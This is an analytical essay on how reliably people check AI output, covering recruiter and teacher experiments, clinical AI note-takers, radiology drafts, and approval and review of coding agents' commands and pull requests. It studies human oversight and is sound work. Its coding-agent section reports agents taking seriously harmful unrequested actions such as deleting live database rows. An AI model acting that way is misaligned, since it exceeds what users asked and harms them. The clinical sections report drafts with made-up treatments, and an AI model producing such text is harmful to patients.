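The accuracy of an AI system can change how hard people work. For the 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual hourly rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each read 44 job applications and decided which candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers.

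The main comparison used two prediction models that software engineers had built for an earlier study, so the errors were the models' own and not planted. One group of recruiters got advice from a model that was right about 75% of the time, and a second group from one that was right about 85% of the time. A third group got advice that was almost always right, and a fourth got none. Everyone with AI advice knew roughly how accurate it was, and had eight practice rounds with feedback before the 32 applications that counted. The table gives Dell'Acqua's estimates, which adjust for differences between the recruiters.

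| AI advice | Recruiters followed it | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 72% |
| Right 75% of the time | 53% | 30 | 75% |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| Almost always right | 85% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters with the better of the two imperfect models spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the weaker one, which fits the economic account of checking. But recruiters with the better model spent about as long as those with no AI advice, so it would be just as accurate to say that the weaker model led recruiters to put in extra effort. The number of sections recruiters opened in each application hardly differed between the groups.

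The evidence is weak for Dell'Acqua's best-known claim, that the better model led to worse decisions. The difference between 75% and 74% could easily be due to chance. On a second measure, which combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, the group with the weaker model did better, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the recruiters would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed the better model. Their own decisions were right about 74% of the time. They lost accuracy by overruling good advice, as the fact-checkers did in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, so "asleep" seems a poor description of them. Even recruiters who knew that their advice was right more than 99% of the time rejected it in about 15% of cases.

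Collins also notes that the instructions for the two imperfect models differed in tone as well as in the percentage. They described one model as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the other as performing "well" and making "some". The recruiters may have responded to this wording. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

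The 53% agreement rate in the table is puzzling, too. A recruiter who ignored the weaker model and was right 72% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the model's, would still have agreed with it on about 61% of applications (0.75 × 0.72 + 0.25 × 0.28). Perhaps some recruiters who saw its advice contradicted it on purpose, but whatever the reason, 53% is an uncertain guide to how often people defer to a mediocre system.

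Some faults in AI advice don't appear in any single recommendation. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen CVs for 16 occupations with a simulated AI system that preferred candidates of some races. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that people showed little bias when they chose without suggestions, but their choices matched a severely biased system's picks about 90% of the time. A reviewer may find every name on one shortlist defensible and be able to see the bias only by comparing many shortlists. Nobody is assigned to make that comparison when an organisation asks people to approve shortlists one at a time.

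### The same wrong mark from a colleague and from an AI system

Unlike these experiments, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) compared how people review the same errors in an AI's work and in a colleague's. The participants were 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each saw one student's exercise, a list showing which of the five parts of the answer were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, chosen at random, four parts were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposed one was too harsh. For the others, only one part was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposed one was too lenient. Teachers were also randomly told that the proposed mark came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. They then gave the mark they thought the exercise deserved.

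Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one. The average gap would have been 3 points if every teacher had left the 5 in place, and zero if all had corrected it fully.

| Proposed mark | Gap when a colleague gave it | Gap when an AI system gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected overly harsh marks less when they thought an AI system had given them. The paper's headline figure is that the AI label widened the gap by 22%, or 0.30 points (margin of error 0.10 to 0.50), in a statistical model that adjusts for the teachers' characteristics. Without that adjustment, the difference is 0.20 points, or 14%. For lenient marks, the difference was small and in the other direction, and could easily be due to chance.

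Teachers therefore closed about 54% of the gap when the overly harsh mark was attributed to a colleague and about 47% when it was attributed to an AI system. The remaining gap was 1.39 points under the colleague's name and 1.59 under the AI label, even though the teachers had a list of the right and wrong answers. The label had an effect, but most of the problem was that people are slow to change an existing mark, whether it came from a person or an AI system.

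It isn't clear why the label mattered. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to a belief that the AI grader was competent, but they also report that teachers rated the AI system's ability below the colleague's, for harsh and lenient marks alike. The teachers gave these ratings after marking, so some may have been justifying the marks they had just given. The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, held a higher degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Some of these differences are too uncertain to rely on, but the one for confidence with technology resembles the finding by Beck and colleagues that people who like automation catch fewer of its errors.

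The teachers had little at stake. No real student would receive the mark, and the reward for finishing the survey was a €0.50 donation to charity. Each teacher also judged only one exercise, so the experiment can't show how their judging would change after fifty.

### Comparing the studies

| Study | Reviewers | Faulty outputs | Stakes | Catch rate | Same error from a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
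| Biro and colleagues | 20 physicians | 4 of 18 | Simulation, no real patients | About 33% | Not tested |
| Anthropic | 1,053 hired testers | 1 command per session | Practice environment | 13.6% | Not tested |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online participants | 4 of 7 | Small payment, bonus for some | 31% to 82%, by type of error | Not tested |
| Dell'Acqua | 181 recruiters | 15% or 25% | Usual pay, bonus up to $20 | Not reported; 74% to 75% of decisions correct | Not tested |
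| Goulas and colleagues | 1,339 teachers | 1 of 1 | Survey, no real student | Closed 47% of the gap on harsh marks | Tested by label: 54% |

Online participants caught a larger share of errors than physicians because finding a wrong digit in a table is easier than recognising an emergency in a parent's message, so the table should not be read as a ranking of professions. The catch rate was highest when people had one figure to check, with its source beside it, and were asked directly whether it was right, and lowest when an error appeared without warning in a series of routine approvals. Most review at work is closer to the second situation, but these studies differ in so many ways that the pattern is only suggestive.

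A missed error could not hurt anyone in any of these experiments. Researchers can't ethically let a planted error reach a patient, but they could plant one in a doctor's real queue of drafts and remove it after the doctor signs. This would test whether real consequences make people more careful. They might, but real work also brings interruptions and a full waiting room, which a simulation leaves out.

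The lack of a comparison with human-written text is the more serious gap, because it affects what the catch rates mean. If physicians also miss two-thirds of the faults in drafts by nurses, the problem is the review rather than the AI drafting, and having nurses write the drafts wouldn't fix it. Several experiments do include people who worked without AI, but this doesn't show whether reviewers miss more errors in AI text than in human-written text. For instance, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading AI explanations made 111 medical students worse at diagnosis than having no explanation, while correct explanations gave no significant benefit. This shows that misleading text does harm, but a textbook with the same mistake might have done as much.

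The answer probably varies with the error. People who compare two numbers in a table have little reason to do it differently if a colleague typed one of them. Who wrote the draft is more likely to matter when it misses an emergency. A nurse who was unsure about the child might have written "please check this one" at the top of the draft, or rung the doctor, whereas the AI draft was as fluent about the stomach bug as about everything else. Reviewers also learn which colleagues make which mistakes. The experiment by Goulas and colleagues doesn't capture any of this, because it changed only the label and kept the exercise and the proposed mark the same. A fuller test would plant the same errors in drafts by people and by AI systems, and show each draft to some reviewers with its true label and to others with a false one.

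A low catch rate alone doesn't show whether AI drafts are more dangerous than the drafts they replace. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 AI drafts and 60 of every 1,000 nurses' drafts contain a serious error, and that doctors catch a third of the errors in both. About 33 errors then reach patients from the AI drafts and 40 from the nurses' drafts. More errors would reach patients from the AI drafts only if doctors caught fewer than 20% of the errors in them. That drop, from a third to less than a fifth, would be much larger than the one the AI label caused among the Greek teachers.

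## Records from clinics: what doctors change in AI drafts

When doctors use AI drafts at work, the software often keeps both the draft and the note the doctor signed. Researchers can compare the two to see what doctors change when a mistake could hurt a real patient. But they don't know in advance which drafts are faulty, as they would in an experiment with planted errors.

### From a consultation to a signed note

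*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, describes how AI note-takers work. A microphone records the conversation between doctor and patient, and speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript that labels each speaker. A large language model picks out what is clinically relevant and arranges it as a draft note. The doctor reviews and approves the draft, which then goes into the patient's record.

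Errors can enter both when software transcribes the consultation and when a language model drafts the note. One speech recognition system changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. The language model also has to leave some things out, and products differ in what they omit. When several AI note-takers processed the same consultation, only 35.8% of their statements agreed.

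A doctor's review can leave a signature, a record of time on screen, and edits. The signature shows only that the doctor approved the note. The time record depends heavily on how the software counts. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, studied 14 emergency departments and found no difference in editing time between clinicians' AI-assisted notes and their ordinary ones. They started timing at the first keystroke or cursor placement and excluded idle time, defined as more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity. Reading a long note can take more than a minute, so this rule may have excluded some careful reading. They also excluded notes with text but no editing time, because they considered zero implausible. This could have removed notes that doctors signed without reading, as well as notes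 they read and found no reason to change.

Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, filmed nine primary care doctors with people playing patients. With an AI note-taker, the doctors typed much less, but the time from the end of the conversation to the finished note averaged 209 seconds, compared with 155 without one. The doctors probably spent about 29 of the 209 seconds waiting for the draft to appear. The increase could be due to chance, and doctors may review more carefully with four cameras running.

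### What an unedited draft can mean

When a doctor signs an AI draft without changing it, the edit record doesn't show whether the doctor read the draft and correctly found nothing wrong, read it and missed an error, or didn't read it.

An independent audit can show the minimum share of faulty drafts that went uncorrected. Suppose auditors compare 1,000 drafts with the recordings and find errors in 200, while doctors edited 100. Even if every edit fixed a faulty draft, half of the faulty drafts went uncorrected. More generally, if e is the share of drafts with errors and m is the share that doctors edited, at least 1 − m/e of the faulty drafts went uncorrected. The true share is probably higher, because some edits will have polished accurate drafts or left the error in place. If doctors edited more drafts than were faulty, the calculation is uninformative.

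In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used an AI note-taker for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and assessed 356 of the drafts for faults (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*).

| Fault | Share of drafts | Drafts in which it posed a serious risk |
|---|---|---|
| Left out something the physician would have included | 18.0% | 7 |
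| Made something up | 11.5% | 9 |
| Included or misattributed something from the conversation by mistake | 9.3% | 5 |
| Showed possible bias | 1.1% | 2 |

32% of the drafts lost marks for at least one fault. In 19 drafts (5.3%), the physician thought a fault could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed. If the same rate applied to the whole pilot, about 400 drafts would have had a fault this serious.

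The supplier had edit records for 960 notes. Physicians left 143 of them (14.9%) untouched and edited the other 85% or so. That is far more than the 32% with faults, so the formula gives no minimum for uncorrected errors. The physicians could have corrected every fault, or they could have changed the wording and missed most of the faults.

The audit wasn't independent either, because physicians assessed drafts of their own consultations. The count left out any errors they missed, and a second doctor with the recording would probably have found more.

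The amount of editing is also a poor guide to how many errors a physician corrected. Physicians changed 9% of the words in the median note, but individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The ear, nose and throat specialists gave full marks to all 26 drafts they assessed, yet they changed a median of 34% of the words in their 21 notes with edit records. They were presumably rewriting drafts to suit their own style or adding detail, whereas correcting a dangerous dose may change only one word in 200.

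### What doctors add and delete

The kinds of changes doctors make to AI drafts are more informative than the amount they change. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) compared transcripts, drafts and final notes for 248 patients at St Vincent's Hospital in Melbourne. The median draft had 168 words. Doctors added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero.

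Doctors made 872 separate additions, and 722 of these (83%) contained information that was in the transcript but missing from the draft. This is good evidence that they read many of the drafts and compared them with what they remembered.

If these drafts resembled the ones at Davis, where about one in nine contained something made up, most of them had nothing false for the doctor to delete, so the median of zero deletions doesn't show that doctors let false statements through. The word counts are inconsistent. The drafts had 44,589 words in total, so adding 18,140 and deleting 2,274 should have left about 60,500, but the final notes had 54,140. The automated comparison may have missed some deletions or counted too many additions.

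Akhlaghi and colleagues estimate that the tool saved 7.1 hours of documentation, but they did not time anyone. They assumed that doctors read every draft in full at 238 words a minute, so the estimate is not evidence of how much doctors actually read. The company that makes the tool supplied it for the study and is listed among the authors' affiliations.

Doctors elsewhere mainly shorten and reorganise wordy text in AI drafts, according to *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026). Whether doctors add or cut text probably depends on how long the product's drafts are and what the specialty needs.

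Many edits concern facts that matter for treatment. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) classified 713 edited passages from 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. About 40% involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medication and 26% diagnoses, while only 7% involved tone or degree of certainty. A passage could belong to several categories. In one example, a clinician changed a twice-daily dose of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, from "one pump" to 500 mg. The study included only edited notes, so it can't show how often clinicians left drafts unchanged.

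In interviews for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), 30 clinicians from the same health system explained such changes. Some had found another person's details in the patient's note, including a spouse's transplant. Others said a draft had presented a diagnosis they were only considering as confirmed. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found the same concern in edit records, where clinicians replacing text added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them. Most interviewees used the tool heavily, and they may check drafts more carefully than colleagues who were less willing to talk about it.

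### The splint that nobody applied

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), a study in Seoul, combined edit records with an audit of AI drafts. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases, first by hand and then by editing AI drafts. The drafts reduced the median writing time from 69.5 to 32 seconds.

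The researchers found one fabrication in the 50 drafts, a statement that staff had applied a splint and a dressing when they hadn't. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. That catch rate of 83% is much higher than in most of the experiments with planted errors. But with one error and six reviewers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The physicians also had an unusual advantage, because they had written notes on the same 50 patients by hand, with only an hour's break before they saw the drafts.

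Six drafts left something out. The researchers checked for the same items in notes that physicians had written from scratch, and 21 of those 36 notes (58%) had left them out too. This suggests that many of the omissions were things doctors don't consider worth recording. Most studies lack this comparison with human work.

Three other physicians then rated all the notes without knowing who or what had written them. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the unedited drafts slightly higher than the edited versions for correctness (4.45 vs. 4.38) and completeness (4.34 vs. 4.23). The edited notes were more concise. The raters often disagreed about correctness, and the differences in correctness and completeness were not significant when the researchers counted only each rater's first 50 cases. Still, the result is a reason not to treat every edit as a correction, since doctors can cut a useful detail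 or introduce an error.

### Faster approval of X-ray reports

If people become complacent as they get used to an AI system, their reviews should get faster, as they did in *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*, a 2025 study by Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues. Five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays, each with an AI draft of the findings, in seven batches. According to the Radiology Business article *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, the average time per image fell from 25.8 seconds to 19.3, and the share of drafts the radiologists approved unchanged rose from 54.6% to 60.2%.

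Learning could produce both trends. Radiologists may have got used to the software and the layout of the drafts, learned where the drafts tended to go wrong, and stopped rewording sentences that were already acceptable. Complacency could produce the same trends if they looked less carefully at each image. A radiologist could also become quicker with the software and less careful with it at the same time.

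We can't tell from the approval rate alone whether radiologists are catching fewer faulty drafts. Suppose each batch has 100 drafts, of which 30 are faulty. In the first batch, radiologists approve 50 sound drafts and 5 faulty ones, so they catch 25 of the 30 faulty drafts, a catch rate of 83%. By the last batch, their approval rate has risen from 55% to 60%. The catch rate is still 83% if the five extra approvals are sound drafts that they would once have reworded, but it falls to 67% if all five are faulty.

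To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need independent specialists to identify the faulty drafts, and would then calculate the share that radiologists caught in each batch. A share that held steady or rose as reading times fell would favor learning, while a falling share would mean radiologists were giving up accuracy for speed. The batches would have to be equally difficult, and a second group reading the same images without drafts would show how much of the gain came from practice alone.

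Hong and colleagues wrote that greater comfort with approving drafts "did not necessarily impact the diagnostic accuracy of the final reports", which is a weaker claim than saying accuracy held steady. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) reports that the radiologists approved 68.9% of drafts without changes when the X-ray was normal and 52.6% when it showed an abnormality. This difference is some evidence that they were still paying attention.

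AI drafts can shorten reading times without making the reading worse. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* describes an earlier study by Hong and colleagues in which five radiologists took 34.2 seconds per image without AI drafts and 19.8 seconds with them. With the drafts, their reports were also better, and they detected some kinds of abnormality more often.

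### Where the best figure for human review comes from

O'Kane and colleagues cite a result in favour of review from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018). In a sample of 217 notes that doctors dictated in 2016, the share with at least one clinically significant error fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after people edited the speech recognition output. The study involved no large language model, and two groups of people reviewed the text.

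| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Such errors in all notes |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition output | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After a professional transcriptionist edited it | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor reviewed and signed it | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The total fell by 121 notes, and transcriptionists, whose whole job was to correct the text, accounted for 106 of them. Doctors then roughly halved what was left. People who use an AI note-taker usually get the draft without a transcriptionist's corrections, so the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% doesn't fairly estimate what a doctor's review achieves. But a doctor working alone might well catch more than half of the errors, because no one would have already removed the easy ones.

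Speech recognition errors are also easier to spot than a language model's. In one note, the software wrote "cereal" for "serial", which looks wrong to anyone who reads the sentence. A language model is more likely to write a fluent sentence about a treatment that nobody discussed.

Zhou and colleagues also found that some doctors had barely looked at the notes they signed. When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they left a blank between question marks for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes (7.4%) still contained these blanks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. Doctors signed these notes years before they had AI drafts.

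### Replies that fit badly

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), a Dartmouth paper by Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, estimates how much editing AI replies to patients would need. Dartmouth's news article, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, reports that the researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors, and that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. According to the paper, about 144,000 of those conversations were training data. The tests used 700 messages in three sets, and no clinician edited a draft.

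Seegmiller and colleagues used a language model trained for the purpose to compare each AI draft with a reply that a clinician had written to the same message. The model estimated how much a clinician would need to add and delete to turn the draft into that reply. Drafts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model tested, covered 43% of the content of the clinicians' replies, but only 20% of the drafts' content matched anything in those replies. The researchers combined the two figures into one score and concluded that the best models would reduce editing by 25% to 26%.

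Doctors are still left with roughly three-quarters of the work. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, told Dartmouth that editing 75% of a message may take a doctor more effort than writing it from scratch. He guessed that drafts would bring a substantial benefit only if doctors had to edit less than 30%.

The models often gave advice where a doctor would have asked a question. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the doctor asked if she could be pregnant. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but models without special instructions or training did so in 2% of theirs.

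Doctors also differ from one another. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the estimated editing fell by only 24%, slightly less than with the best AI drafts. A low score therefore shows that a draft differs from what this clinician would have written, not that it is bad, and a busy clinician may decide that such a draft is good enough to send.

Records from live use suggest that clinicians ignore most AI-drafted replies. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which clinicians used between 12% and 36% of the drafts. In one of those studies, they used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. In another, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. These results look very different from those of the simulation by Biro and colleagues,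 in which many physicians sent faulty drafts unchanged. But the live studies used earlier models, and clinicians may rely on drafts more as the drafts improve. The figures also don't show how many of the replies clinicians sent contained errors.

### Why omissions are harder to notice

A doctor may find a false statement by checking each sentence in the draft, but to notice an omission, they have to remember the consultation or go back to the transcript and work out what should be in the note. O'Kane and colleagues make this point about simulation studies, in which omissions may be especially hard to identify.

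Checking for omissions also takes much longer. Reading a 168-word draft takes about 42 seconds at Brysbaert's average speed. If a consultation lasts 15 minutes and people speak at 150 words a minute, the transcript has 2,250 words and takes nine and a half minutes to read. Few doctors have that long for each patient, so they rely on memory, which is less reliable if they sign notes in a batch at the end of the day. In Zhou and colleagues' study, doctors signed half of the notes more than 23 hours after the text was ready.

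O'Kane and colleagues cite one set of figures that puts hallucinations at 1.47% of the sentences in AI notes and omissions at 3.45% of the sentences in transcripts. 44% of the hallucinations and 16.7% of the omissions were serious enough that they could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Multiplying these rates gives serious hallucinations in about 0.65% of note sentences and serious omissions of about 0.58% of transcript sentences. Because a transcript usually has many more sentences than a note, serious omissions are probably more common than serious hallucinations, even though each omission is less likely to be serious.

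Doctors also leave things out of their own notes. O'Kane and colleagues report that, in direct comparisons, AI systems omitted less than clinicians did but made up more. Switching to AI drafts may therefore reduce total omissions. But doctors decide what to leave out when they type a note themselves, and they may not know that anything is missing from a draft they sign.

The Melbourne doctors restored hundreds of missing details, so reviewers notice some omissions, but we don't know how many they missed. A colleague or the patient may later spot a false statement in the signed note, whereas a detail that the draft omitted and the doctor didn't restore remains only in the recording and perhaps the transcript. Some products delete both automatically, which protects patients' privacy but leaves auditors with nothing to compare the note against.

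## Records from software development and AI companies

Anyone can look up how programmers review code in public projects. GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, keeps every proposed change with its comments, its approvals and the time of each. The companies that make coding agents also record what their users approve, and Anthropic has published some of its figures.

### How a coding agent works

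Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that logs customers out of an online shop. The agent opens the relevant files, looks for a likely cause, changes the code and runs the shop's tests. If a test fails, it uses the error message to try another fix, and it may repeat this for minutes or hours. It then usually opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that people can discuss and correct before someone merges it into the main program.

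A programmer can review a coding agent's work at three points. Before starting, the agent can describe in ordinary prose what it plans to change. While working, it can stop at a permission prompt before it runs a command. When it has finished, the programmer or a colleague can read the code in the pull request. Reviewers have more time to check the code than a command, because a bad command may delete a customer database as soon as someone approves it, while bad code does no damage until somebody runs it. But they may have thousands of lines of code to read.

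### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97% and suggested that many users were approving by reflex. However, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

Most of an agent's commands are harmless, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that users are inattentive. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would reject only that one and approve 99.9%. Users who approve 97% reject 30 commands in 1,000, which may or may not include the dangerous one. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less careful, or that newer models proposed fewer bad commands.

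Users reject plans 13 times as often as commands, so they don't approve everything Claude proposes. A plan arrives once, in plain language, and concerns a choice on which the programmer probably has an opinion. Requests to approve commands can arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day, often in the middle of other work, which is the condition under which complacency appeared in the early flight simulations. The 39% rejection rate for plans is good evidence that people read them, but weaker evidence that they catch the bad ones, because there are many reasonable ways to fix a bug and a user may reject a sound plan to ask for a different fix.

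Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which it considers almost equivalent because a Python program can also delete files. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

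The 97% approval rate therefore covers only commands that users had not already exempted. Exempting routine commands should lower the approval rate for the rest, because people would have approved the routine ones anyway. The rate still rose, although Anthropic may have counted prompts differently each time. Someone who runs the agent on a spare copy of the code, on a machine with nothing valuable on it, can reasonably switch prompts off and review the result afterward.

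Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, based on how harmful the agent's actions were and whether the user had asked for them. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Deleting rows from a live database counts as serious on this scale. The figure was 2.4% in auto mode, where an automated check replaces the approval prompts. This suggests that people do approve harmful commands at work, as the hired testers did in Anthropic's experiment.

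The comparison between the two modes is less reliable because users chose which one to use. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on live systems and verifies each action by hand. If many users do this, the manual sessions will include more of the work where a mistake could cause serious harm.

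Auto mode also shifts review to the finished code. According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three pull requests by morning, after seven hours of work that nobody watched.

### Who reviews the finished code

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had opened in public GitHub projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, AI tools alone had reviewed 23%, and people had taken part in reviewing 16%.

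Duma and colleagues also looked at projects that had pull requests from both agents and people. Their counts imply that people took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones in these projects. But about 26% of people's comments on agents' code were instructions to an AI tool, for example to fix a failed check, compared with 2% of their comments on human-written code. The other comments included remarks as brief as "thanks", so not all of them show that someone evaluated the code.

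Even when GitHub shows no review, the programmer who ran the agent may have read the code before opening the pull request. Some of the pull requests were probably never merged.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,860 projects through February 2026. (This Agarwal, at Carnegie Mellon University, is not one of the two whose experiments appeared earlier.) In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests from agents had received no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for human-written code. In projects that sometimes skipped review, people skipped it for 69% of the agents' changes to tests but only 25% of their bug fixes. That seems a sensible way to divide limited time, but a faulty test can hide faults in later code.

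Agents' code also moved through review faster than human-written code. Between May 2025 and early 2026, the median time to merge rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours for agents' code, and from five hours to eight for human-written code. These times include waiting as well as reading. Reviewers left no comments on 50.2% of agents' pull requests, compared with 37.9% of human-written ones.

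The table shows who reviewed merged pull requests in the average project over the whole period. It gives every project equal weight and includes the early months, so its first row is higher than the latest monthly figures.

| People who reviewed it | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the person who wrote it or ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
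| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agents' code gets more independent review than human code depends on whether the programmer who ran the agent counts as an independent reviewer. If the agent is considered the author, the programmer does count, and 65.5% of agents' pull requests had an independent reviewer, compared with 48% of human-written ones. If the agent is considered only a tool, the programmer is reviewing their own work, and the agents' figure drops to 25.4%. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues consider both readings defensible. The programmer wants the change merged, as an author does, but doesn't know the code as well as someone who wrote it.

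Other studies disagree about whether agents' code gets more or less discussion than human code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it examined drew more comments, on average, than human-written ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. An earlier study, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), reported that projects accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and took about as long to review them as human-written ones. The results vary with the choice of agents, projects and cut-offs. More comments could mean that reviewers were more careful or that the code had more problems.

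All of these figures measure review activity, not the defects that reviewers let through. According to Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, studies of pull requests that people merged without comment did not find that the quality of the code explained the lack of comments.

### Whether reviewers relax with experience

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured how individual reviewers changed over time, which averages across projects don't show. It followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in 2025. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, the share that ended in approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4%. The share that requested changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Most reviews on GitHub are comments without a verdict, so these approval rates aren't comparable with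 the 97% for permission prompts.

In the same projects, the approval rate for agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while the rate for human-written code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Smaller changes don't explain the rise either, because the size of the agents' changes hardly varied.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, because the people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reviewer who approves a change usually has less to say about it, whether the code has improved or the reviewer has stopped looking closely. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the agents' code quality. As with the radiologists who approved more AI drafts over time, the records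 are consistent with either learning or complacency.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, confirmed the rise in approvals but found no significant decline in how varied, specific or actionable the comments were. Reviewers made fewer comments, but the average length of a comment barely changed, from 17.6 words at the start to 17.5 at the end.

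These results are compatible with the fall in the share of agents' code that people merged without review. A project may start to require a reviewer for every change while each reviewer approves changes more readily.

### Forty-five times as much code

The amount of code at AI companies has grown far faster than the time people have to read it. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted the Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny as saying he had shipped 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. In an eight-hour day with no meetings, 27 pull requests leave about 18 minutes for each, including the time to instruct Claude.

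According to The Decoder, Anthropic's engineers each shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into production. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports a higher figure from Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing, which put daily code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level. Either output rose more than fivefold in one quarter or the two figures count different things. Other companies report similar shares of AI-written code, though not similar growth in output. TechSpot reports that Google's share is 75%, up from 25% in October 2024.

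Suppose that in 2024 a colleague needed 20 minutes to review the code one engineer wrote in a day. At the same rate, 45 times as much code would take 15 hours. Because engineers review each other's work, the average engineer would have 15 hours of review to do every day. A reviewer who did nothing else for eight hours would get through 53% of it, and one who still had only 20 minutes could spend only about 2% as long on each line as before. In Naito's inequality, V has grown by a factor of 45 while C, the time people have, has stayed roughly the same.

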